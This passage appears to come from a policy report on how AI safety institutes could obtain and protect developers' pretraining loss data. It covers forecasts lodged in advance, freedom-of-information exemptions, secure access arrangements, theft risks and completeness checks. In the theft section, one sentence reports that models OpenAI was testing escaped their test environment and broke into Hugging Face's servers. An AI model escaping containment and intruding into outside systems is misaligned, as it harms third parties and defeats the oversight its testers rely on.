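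**Compute.** Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so an analyst can check this column against the previous two. For example, the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, from Marin, a project that trains language models in public, gives figures that imply 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, close to the stated 3 × 10^20. The check is harder for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. An analyst who used the larger number would overestimate its compute eightfold. The developer should therefore explain how it counted. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 15 didn't explain how they counted parameters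 or compute, although the choice can change the result.

A developer could hide the absolute scale of its runs by dividing every compute figure by the same number. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did this in a chart that set GPT-4's compute to 1. The division changes the constant k in the simple scaling law but leaves E and the exponent a unchanged, so an analyst can still look for a departure from the law. The developer would also have to rescale parameters and tokens, or the analyst could work out the compute from them. With all these figures rescaled, the institute could not compare developers or say at what scale a slowdown began.

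**Held-out loss.** OpenAI measured GPT-4's held-out loss on its own internal code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a 2025 talk by OpenAI staff, quotes the staff as saying this code is still their best test. Outsiders cannot repeat a measurement on private code. Programmers also keep changing the code, so the developer would at least have to use one fixed version for every run.

Training loss is a poor substitute for held-out loss. Late in the training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, the training loss shifted to a new level while the held-out loss stayed steady, probably because a poor shuffling method had grouped similar texts together. Training loss may also include penalties that developers add to keep a run stable, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) raises this possibility for some of Marin's logs. The table should contain only the prediction error, without any such penalties.

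**Learning-rate schedule.** A model looks worse if the developer measures it before lowering the learning rate. Some developers keep the rate high for most of a run and briefly lower it at intervals to check the model's progress. Marin did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, lowering the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 during the first part of the run. An analyst needs to know whether each loss comes from the end of a low-rate phase. Differences in schedule also help explain why a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing data more slowly than model size, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing them equally. Training settings in general matter enough that accounting for all of them reduced the error of loss predictions by 20–40% in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026).

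**Data-mixture version.** Scaling laws differ from one dataset to another, as *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) discusses, so a forecast based on one mixture of web pages, books and code may not hold for another. For a basic test, the analyst only needs to know which runs used the same mixture, so the developer can share a label such as "v1" and keep the contents secret.

**Stopped or restarted.** Marin's 32-billion-parameter run became unstable after 80,000 steps. The team tried two repairs, discarded both, changed the model's design and continued from a saved copy. Later it repeated the whole final phase of training because of faults in the data. The finished model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, but the project processed about 7.5 trillion. An analyst should use the smaller number to test the scaling law and the larger one to judge what the model cost. This column can also suggest a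 cause for a shortfall, but it doesn't help if the developer leaves a failed run out of the table.

### Converting loss to bits per byte

Analysts can compare models with different tokenizers by measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an English letter usually takes up one. The conversion is

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (bytes per token × ln 2)

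Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. In the run table, suppose tokenizer A is the one from Meta's Llama 3 models, which averages 4.57 bytes per token on English text according to Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. Tokenizer B averages 4.15, so it splits the same text into about 10% more tokens. The forecast and the result are then

forecast: 2.10 / (4.57 × 0.693) = 0.663 bits per byte

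result: 1.95 / (4.15 × 0.693) = 0.678 bits per byte

The result is 0.015 bits per byte worse than the forecast, or about 0.05 nats per token with tokenizer A. The loss per token fell only because the tokens were shorter.

Real tokenizer changes can be larger. Anthropic warned customers that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 could turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous version did. At that ratio, a loss of 2.10 nats per token would drop to 1.56 without any improvement in prediction. In the invented example, that is a bigger drop than the developer gets from raising compute a thousandfold, from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. Longer tokens raise the loss per token. SuperBPE, which can join several words into one token, averages 6.16 bytes per token and would raise the same loss from 2.10 to 2.83.

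The developer should measure bytes per token on the held-out text, because the figure varies with the kind of text. The amount of preceding text a model can see also matters, so Limisiewicz and colleagues gave every model 8,192 bytes. A fixed number of tokens would have given models with longer tokens more text to work from. They also found that the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model predicts for a given amount of compute, and converting the units doesn't remove that effect. It is safer to use the same tokenizer for the scaling ladder and the large run.

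### Full logs and checkpoints

Training logs record the loss and other measurements throughout a run, and checkpoints are copies of the model the developer saves along the way. An analyst could use the logs to see when a run became unstable, and the checkpoints to measure the loss on a text the institute had chosen. Checkpoints from the middle of a run also make scaling-law fits much more accurate, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024).

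Even a large collection of logs may be incomplete. *Pre-training under infinite compute* comes with public logs of about 2,000 runs, but it mentions many smaller, earlier runs that helped the researchers develop their intuitions. An institute would also need considerable staff time to read such logs. It could reserve such requests for cases where a run table shows a shortfall that it can't explain.

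### Lodging the forecast in advance

A developer that writes its forecast after a run can choose one that matches the result. It might leave out an awkward small run, use a different formula or adjust its estimate of E, and it could probably defend each choice. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond the runs used to fit it, so an analyst would struggle to prove a convenient forecast wrong.

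A forecast made partway through the run has a similar weakness. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* reports that Claude Opus 5, given the first 20% of a run and its settings, predicted the rest with an average error of 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last known loss. The model in that run was very small, so forecasts for large runs may be less accurate, but a developer could still learn a lot about the result before the run ended. The deadline for lodging a forecast should therefore be the start of the run.

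OpenAI says it predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute and no partial results. It published the prediction afterwards, so readers have to trust its account of the timing. Marin registers its forecasts beforehand. Its forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, trained with 10^23 FLOP, was within 0.2% of the final loss. For the 129-billion-parameter model, Liang reports that the team registered a forecast of 2.252 and the finished run reached a lower loss. At a loss of 2.10, 0.2% is 0.004 nats, so a forecast that accurate would make a shortfall of 0.05 obvious. Two good forecasts from one project don't establish that every developer can forecast as well.

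A developer could deliberately forecast too high a loss to make the forecast easier to meet. To guard against this, the institute should collect the scaling ladder results when the developer submits its forecast, and fit its own prediction to them. The forecast should also specify the planned compute, held-out text, tokenizer and margin of error. If the developer changed its recipe during the run, as Marin did, it would file a dated amendment.

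A developer that doesn't want to reveal its forecast early could submit a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code. After the run, the developer would hand over the forecast and the institute would check that it produced the same code. The forecast document should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could try every plausible loss until the code matched. The institute should accept only one hash per run, or a developer could submit several forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

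### What a rival could learn

A rival would learn little from a statement that a run met its forecast, except that the run took place and that pretraining still worked as expected at that scale. Even that might encourage the rival to pay for a similar run.

Fitted coefficients would help the rival estimate the return on that run. In the earlier example, the formula predicts that increasing compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP will lower the loss by another 0.08 nats. The rival could compare this gain with the run's cost without training its own scaling ladder. It would learn less about the quality of the developer's data, because the coefficients also depend on the tokenizer and the held-out text.

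A run table would reveal more about training efficiency. Suppose a rival measures its own models on the same text and needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a loss that the developer reaches with 10^25. The rival then knows that the developer has better methods or better data. It could investigate the data by training models with the same numbers of parameters and tokens as the developer's. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* uses pairs of models matched in this way to compare datasets. Requiring every developer to measure loss on a common text would make such comparisons easier for the institute and for any rival that obtained the table.

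The table could also reveal a change of strategy. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 partly because additional post-training brought better returns. A rival that saw the pretraining runs might notice such a decision before the model came out.

Full logs would show a rival how the developer had solved practical problems. According to Marin's public account, a change to the model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, stopped the sudden jumps in loss. A rival could adopt that solution without repeating the failed attempts. With the logs of an unfinished run, it might also predict the final loss before the developer had measured it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the average error rose from 0.045 to 0.58 when Claude was given the curve without the run's settings, so withholding the settings would offer some protection.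 Checkpoints would be the most damaging material to lose because they contain the model itself.

A chart may reveal as much as a run table. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, which had not published the underlying table. An institute should therefore treat its charts of loss data as confidential too.

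### Why a developer might agree or refuse

A developer whose runs have met their forecasts could gain from sharing its records. An institute's confirmation would reassure investors more than the company's own word, and rivals wouldn't see the figures. The institute could also tell participants in general terms whether other companies' forecasts were holding up, which the developer might want to know. The developer would have to weigh these benefits against the risks that the data would leak, that officials would misread it, and that more requests would follow. Legal protection could reduce the risk of a leak but would have little effect on the others.

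Economic theory suggests that companies should find it hard to hide bad news by staying silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. In one example from Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

Suppose four companies have loss shortfalls of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 nats, and investors know each company has measured its own. The company with no shortfall publishes its result, because otherwise investors would judge it by the average of all four. Investors now know that the silent companies have worse results, so the company with 0.02 does better by publishing too. The company with 0.05 then has the same reason to publish. Only the company with 0.10 stays silent, and investors can infer that its shortfall is the largest.

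This reasoning requires that companies can prove their results at little cost and that investors know the results exist. Neither condition holds well for loss data, because publication would help rivals and outsiders often can't tell whether a large run has finished or even taken place. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of teaching slides from Duke University, explains that when disclosure is costly or a manager may have no news, investors can't assume the worst when a company stays silent. People also disclose less in practice than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, instead of revealing nearly everything.

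A company may also have audiences that want different news. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safest choice when a company is unsure what its audience prefers. A surprisingly low loss would please investors but might prompt rivals to copy the developer's methods or speed up their own plans.

Confidentiality weakens the argument further. If the agreement is secret, investors don't know which developers have refused and can't penalise them. If the list of participants is public but the results are secret, a company with a large shortfall can join and look the same as the others. If the institute publishes a verdict on each company, the pressure to take part returns, because investors will wonder why a company has no verdict. A company that expects a bad verdict may still prefer to stay out, and the institute would then see mostly healthy runs.

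The institute could reduce this bias by signing agreements before developers know their results. If a company lodged a forecast and later refused to submit the final loss, the institute could reasonably suspect that the run had fallen short of it, although the company might have postponed or cancelled the run. Investors could suspect the same if the public knew that the forecast had been lodged.

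If a developer refuses a data request, the institute should try to find out whether the developer is hiding a slowdown from investors or an advance from rivals. It could offer to publish a verdict based on a rescaled run table with few details, or to publish nothing if the developer shares the full table. A developer worried about rivals should prefer the first offer, and one worried about investors should prefer the second. The choice wouldn't prove the developer's motive, since it might also distrust the institute's security or its analysis.

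If the main concern is revealing an advance to rivals, the institute could publish only whether the loss exceeded the forecast by more than an agreed margin. A run that matched its forecast and one that did much better would then receive the same verdict, so rivals would not learn about the advance. This limit would not help a developer hide a slowdown.

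## Keeping the data confidential in law and in practice

In the United States, Britain and the EU, a government body would probably refuse a request from a member of the public for a developer's loss data. The law gives weaker protection to the body's own analysis of the data and to the data-sharing agreement. It also does little to stop the data from circulating within government, so a developer would have to rely on the terms it had negotiated and on technical limits to access.

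Suppose the developer in the earlier example has given its run table to all three bodies. The table shows four runs, and the largest missed its forecast of 2.10 nats per token by 0.05. Each body has written a short memo with its own estimate of the shortfall. A journalist then asks each body for the table, the memo and the sharing agreement.

### The request to CAISSI

The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to the records of federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. Courts used to ask in most cases whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least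 when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether information can be confidential without that promise.

The run table should easily qualify for the exemption, because developers restrict access to such figures even among their own staff and a written agreement would provide the promise of confidentiality. The developer could lose the exemption for any figures it later published.

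Since 2016 an agency can withhold a record only if it can also foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits the release. A federal appeals court held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial interests. The developer could argue that a rival would use the table to estimate the return on its next training run. That argument weakens as the runs get older. The journalist could not win by showing that the public needs to know about a slowdown, because Exemption 4 has no public-interest test.

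CAISI staff could not choose to release the table either. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The company cannot sue under that Act, but the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can ask a court to block an unlawful release. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before releasing such information, which gives them time to object.

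Exemption 4 would cover the estimated shortfall in CAISSI's memo, since a reader could use it to work out the developer's result. CAISSI would have to release any part of the memo it could reasonably separate from that estimate, such as a general description of its method, unless another exemption applied. The exemptions don't apply to Congress, so a committee could demand both the table and the memo and might then make them public.

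### Whether the US testing agreements add protection

Federal law offers stronger protection under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a government laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. The government may never disclose confidential commercial information that the outside party brings to the project. The agency can also protect the project's own results, but only for up to five years. The developer's run table would therefore be protected for as long as it remained confidential, while the memo could become open to records requests after five years. That could matter for a study of slowdown, which might still be using its earliest results then.

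The testing agreements are probably not CRADAs, although their texts are not public. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding. The centre did use the term CRADA for an agreement it signed with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026. An agreement called an MOU could still legally be a CRADA, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute and do. A developer that wants the extra protection should explicitly ask for a CRADA.

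### The request to AISI

AISI belongs to a government department, which would handle the journalist's request under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The two most important exemptions treat the public interest in opposite ways.

Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The exemption is absolute, so the Act's general public-interest test does not apply. The public interest still matters indirectly, because a person sued for breach of confidence can argue that the disclosure served it. The law presumes that the information should stay secret unless the public interest in disclosing it is strong enough to override the duty of confidence.

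Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. To withhold it, the authority must show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. If the two were evenly balanced, AISI would have to release information covered only by section 43 but could withhold information covered by section 41.

Section 41 should protect the run table, which AISI obtained from the developer in confidence, but it probably would not protect AISI's agreement with the developer. In 2006 the Information Tribunal ruled that Derry City Council had not "obtained" its agreement with the airline Ryanair on airport charges, because the council had negotiated it. AISI would have to rely on section 43 or another exemption to withhold its agreement. The same applies to most of the memo, except passages from which a reader could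 work out the developer's figures.

A journalist who disagreed with a refusal could complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, and either could order AISI to release the information. AISI could promise to consult the developer and to defend a refusal, but it could not guarantee that the refusal would be upheld.

### The request to the AI Office

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

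The deletion rule reassures developers but makes a slowdown harder to study. If the AI Office obtained a final loss to check one company's risk assessment, it might have to delete the figure after the check. It would then have nothing to compare with the company's next run two years later. To keep the figure, the office would need to state a longer-term purpose in its request and show that this purpose fell within its powers.

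The journalist's request would fall under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents access to documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Another exception protects inspections, investigations and audits, and would help keep the data confidential if the AI Office had obtained it while investigating the developer.

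The Commission can presume that releasing some kinds of file would do harm. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this for merger investigations in *Commission v Éditions Odile Jacob* (2012). In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), however, it let the EU's medicines regulator release a report on a clinical trial because the manufacturer had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it. It is uncertain which approach the courts would take to files under the AI Act. A developer could prepare for having to show specific harm by explaining, column by column, what a rival could learn from its table.

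### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The US government has already had to defend in court the secrecy of its dealings with AI developers. The case is about the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models, and most of the dispute concerns the government's own rules.

On 7 August 2026 the campaign group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for six kinds of record. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the text of the framework, the names of the companies that officials had invited or considered, and the legal authority for the scheme. It also covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group sued on 1 September. It explained in its *Complaint* (2026) that it wanted the procedures and the terms on which companies take part, not classified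 material such as the benchmarks that decide which models count.

Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that officials had given to companies, the documents naming "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes. The government replied on 30 October with a letter and an index, which Protect Democracy published. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found and claimed it could not separate out any part for release.

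| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The index lists no record of the terms for GOLD EAGLE, and the only record the government cites on legal authority is the draft order. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. By early December there were no reports of a court ruling on the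 exemptions.

Some of the government's claims look open to challenge. Exemption 1 requires that a document be properly classified, but Protect Democracy's complaint cites press reports from August in which a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified. Officials can, under strict conditions, classify a document after someone has requested it, which may explain the contradiction. Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to documents that an agency had exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests. The government's Exemption 5 claim may be weaker because White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

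A developer could not count on all of these exemptions to protect its loss data. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and a model's loss is not a cyber threat. The Act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gave its next expiry date as 30 September 2026. The records in the index all predate that expiry date. Exemption 1 would help only if the government classified the loss data, and the developer's own staff might then need security clearance to discuss the results.

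Exemption 4 would apply, but the government is interpreting it broadly in this case. Officials decided which trusted partners could use a model before release, and the government now says it can withhold those decisions because they derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. By similar reasoning, it could withhold a finding that a large run fell short of its forecast, because the finding derives from confidential loss data. To prevent this, the developer and the institute would have to agree before the data arrived on what the institute could publish.

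A developer would want to read the framework's terms on confidentiality and intellectual property before sharing anything. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was also meant to cover cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the terms. If an agreement on loss data were equally secret, the public could not tell which agencies saw the figures or whether the company could veto an unwelcome result.

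An institute could keep the data confidential and still publish a standard agreement, leaving out only the names and technical details that need protection. If passages in the US government's framework would reveal something about classified testing, the government could black them out.

### Three ways to give an institute access

Freedom-of-information laws generally apply only to information that a public body holds or that someone else holds for it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled that a private research group's raw data were not government records, even though a federal agency had funded the work and had a right to see them. If an institute analysed loss data without taking a copy, a journalist could normally request only the institute's notes and results.

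**A reading room at the developer.** American courts use a similar arrangement in software disputes, where each side's experts may need to inspect the other's secret code. For loss data it could work as follows:

1. The developer and the institute agree on the columns of the run table and on the calculations the analysts may perform.
2. The developer puts the table on a computer without a network connection and gives the institute a cryptographic hash of the file, so that it cannot swap the file later.
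3. Two named analysts bring their own program, which the developer has inspected for anything that would copy the data.
4. The analysts run the program and write down the results. Their phones stay outside.
5. The developer checks the notes for figures that the parties agreed to keep in the room. It has no right to remove a conclusion because it is unfavourable.

The developer keeps the only copy, which makes this option attractive to a company that doubts the institute's security. But the analysts have limited time, rely on the developer's equipment, and cannot compare two companies' tables side by side.

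**A secure government system.** An institute that wants to compare developers could keep all the tables on its own isolated system. Each developer would encrypt its file and send it to named analysts, who could work on it only inside the system. A second official would check every result before it left, and the system would record who had opened each file. Britain's Office for National Statistics gives approved researchers access to sensitive data in much this way. Axios reports that the US framework has similar requirements for models, calling for high-security storage and detailed logs of who has access. This option suits a multi-year study, but it puts several companies' secrets in one place and leaves the government holding records that people can request.

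**Remote queries.** The data can also stay on the developer's server while the institute sends programs to run on it. The developer first provides a fake table with the same columns as the real one, which an analyst at the institute uses to write and test a program. The developer then reviews the program and, if it approves, runs it on the real table and returns only the result. For example, the program might fit a scaling law to the three smaller runs, predict the loss of the largest and report whether the actual loss exceeded the prediction by more than 0.03 nats.

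Harmless-looking answers can reveal the underlying figures when someone combines them. Measured with the same tokenizer, the four runs have losses of 2.49, 2.33, 2.20 and 2.15. An analyst who learned that the average was 2.2925 for all four runs and 2.34 for the three smaller ones could calculate the result of the largest:

4 × 2.2925 − 3 × 2.34 = 2.15

Yes-or-no answers have the same weakness if the analyst can choose the threshold. If the analyst knows that the loss is between 2.00 and 2.32, asking whether it is above 2.16 halves the range, and five such questions narrow it to 0.01 nats. The parties should fix the threshold before the run and limit the number of queries.

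Adding random noise to answers, as statistical agencies often do, would not help much here. In a database of thousands of people, the noise can hide any one person and still leave the averages nearly correct. The run table has only four rows, and the shortfall concerns one of them. Noise large enough to hide that run's loss would usually hide a shortfall of 0.05 nats as well.

### What CAISI and OpenMined agreed

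CAISI took a step towards remote queries on 27 March 2026, when it announced the CRADA with OpenMined, which develops free software that lets organisations analyse one another's data without handing them over. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the partners will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the models or the test questions must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft. Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains that researchers can use PySyft to analyse private information without seeing or copying it.

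The announcement doesn't mention training records or name any AI developer as a participant. It gives AI's effects on workers and productivity as examples of what the research might help measure. But loss data would be technically easy to handle, because an ordinary laptop can fit a scaling law to a run table in seconds, whereas testing a large model inside a protected system can take a lot of computing power.

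The harder task would be deciding which results may leave the developer's server, because a table with so few rows can reveal so much. The legal protection in the CRADA statute covers information from parties to the agreement, and the announced parties are CAISI and OpenMined. A developer that let CAISI query its loss data would need its own agreement to get that protection. CAISI also could not use queries to verify that the table was genuine, since the program would analyse whatever figures the developer had put on the server.

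### Theft

Loss data are harder to protect from theft than model weights. The weights of the largest model in the example take up about 1.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a security team can watch for unusually large transfers. The run table would fit in a text message, and an analyst could memorise its most important number.

Hackers also target government systems. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of the US commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. Staff discussing loss figures by ordinary email may be a bigger weakness than the system that stores the table, so an institute should ban it.

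The testing institutes face another danger because they run models that are good at hacking. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute should keep loss data on a separate network from the one where it tests models.

### Sharing with other agencies and governments

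The laws that keep loss data from the public were not designed to stop one agency from sharing the data with another. A US official who gives confidential information to another agency for official purposes usually has legal authority to do so and does not breach the Trade Secrets Act. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that experts from other agencies can already join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. NIST lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies among those CAISI coordinates with. A developer could ask for an agreement that names the agencies allowed to see its data and requires its consent before any other agency sees it.

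Data may also pass between countries. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners under the US framework. The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply.

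Once a second government has a copy of the data, that government's disclosure laws also apply. If AISI sent a developer's table of training runs to CAISI, a journalist could request it under US freedom of information law, and a congressional committee could demand it. The developer would be safer giving the table to each institute directly, under separate agreements that forbid the institutes to exchange it. The institutes could still compare their conclusions if the developer agreed.

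An American developer would also have to check whether US export controls allowed it to send the data to AISI, because those controls can cover technical information as well as products.

### Use by regulators and courts

A developer may worry that figures it shares for research will lead to enforcement. In the United States, CAISSI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the bureau issued a directive on 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer might fear that an unusually low loss would prompt a similar directive before anyone had tested the finished model.

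The AI Office does both research and enforcement. A run table lists the compute of every run, so it could show that a company had crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold without notifying the Commission. AISI has no regulatory powers, but it is part of the same government as departments that write rules for the companies.

An agreement could limit the institute to research and forbid it to pass the data to enforcement staff. A regulator with the necessary powers could still demand the same records from the developer, and a court could order their disclosure, for instance if shareholders sued a company for hiding a failed training run.

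American aviation has a more reliable arrangement for sensitive safety reports. Pilots send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before passing the information on. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules bar it from using these reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A federal statute also lets the FAA withhold safety information that people submit voluntarily. CAISI can promise similar treatment in a contract, but no statute defines its role, and a later administration could change its policy.

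### Trading on unpublished results

Knowing about a loss shortfall could be worth a great deal to an investor. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing share offerings that could be among the largest in history. An official who knew that a company's largest training run had failed could avoid buying its shares or advise a friend not to buy them.

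US law covers trading on confidential information even before a company lists, because the general ban on securities fraud applies to private as well as public shares. The ban can apply to people who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal employees owe such a duty. In Britain and the EU, the market-abuse rules apply once a company has applied to have its shares admitted to trading. An official who bought private shares before then might escape those rules but could still breach the duty of confidence and the terms of their employment.

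The information could also affect companies that are already listed. If a large pretraining run failed, investors might expect developers to buy fewer chips, and chipmakers' shares could fall. In a comparable case, *SEC v. Panuwat*, an employee of a drug company learned that it was about to be sold and bought options in a different company, whose share price he expected to rise. A US jury found him liable for insider trading in 2024. An institute that banned its analysts only from trading in the developer's shares would not prevent this kind of trading.

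The institute could keep a list of everyone who knows a result and forbid them to trade securities of AI developers, their main investors and their suppliers until the result is public or no longer matters. The list should include outside contractors and officials in other agencies. If the institute used remote queries, the list could be very short, because the only people outside the company who knew anything would be those who had seen the answer.

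## Checking that the submitted data are accurate and complete

An institute can easily check most of the figures in a run table, but confirming that the table includes every run is much harder. A developer can hide a loss shortfall by leaving out runs, without falsifying any figures.

### How true figures can mislead

In the earlier example, the largest run missed its forecast of 2.10 nats per token by 0.05. A developer could shrink or remove that shortfall using only real measurements:

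- It could leave out runs. A developer that trained its large model three times might report only the best attempt. It could also leave out a good run near the top of its scaling ladder, which makes the forecast easier to meet. Suppose it replaces its 10^25 FLOP run, which reached 2.20, with a badly tuned run of the same size that reached 2.23. If E stays at 1.70, the forecast for the largest run rises from 2.10 to about 2.13.
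- It could choose the held-out text after seeing the results. Among twenty candidate texts, there may be one on which the largest run happens to meet its forecast.
- It could use held-out text that has leaked into the training data. Larger models tend to memorise more, so a leak usually helps the largest run most.
- It could change the data mixture for the largest run. If the held-out text is computer code, adding more code to the training data lowers the measured loss, even if the model gets worse at predicting other text.
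- It could count compute differently from run to run. If it includes abandoned steps for the small runs but not for the large one, the large run looks smaller than it was and the forecast rises.

Some of these problems also arise by accident. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares the training compute of several models in one chart. The figure for its own model includes pretraining and two later stages but leaves out reinforcement learning. The figure for MiniCPM5 2B covers only one trillion tokens from a middle stage of training. The report explains these differences in notes, and an institute should ask developers for similar notes.

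### Parameters, tokens and compute

The easiest check needs only the run table and the rule that training compute (C) is about six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND. For each parameter and token, two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the model.

At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer states 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for this run, at least one of the figures for parameters, tokens and compute is wrong, or the developer has counted in an unusual way.

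The rule fails for some models. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of analysing scaling, uses a fuller formula:

C = 6T[L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

T is the number of training tokens, L the number of layers, d the width of the model, h the width of a larger block inside each layer, V the size of the vocabulary and S the number of tokens in each training sequence. All the terms count parameters, as 6ND does, except 2Sd, which is the work of relating each token to the others in its sequence. In a 400-billion-parameter model with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, this term adds about 8% to the compute when sequences are 8,192 tokens long and about 135% when they are 131,072 tokens long. Developers often use such long sequences only at the end of pretraining, so the error from omitting the term is usually much smaller over a whole run.

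Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and counting just those parameters may not be enough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training, multiplies its figures for these models by 1.5 to allow for the extra work of directing tokens to the right parts of the model.

The rule also misses work that went into a different model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model may reach a lower loss than its own compute normally allows. If a developer used distillation to train its largest model but none of the smaller ones, it could meet its forecast even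 though gains from ordinary pretraining were slowing down.

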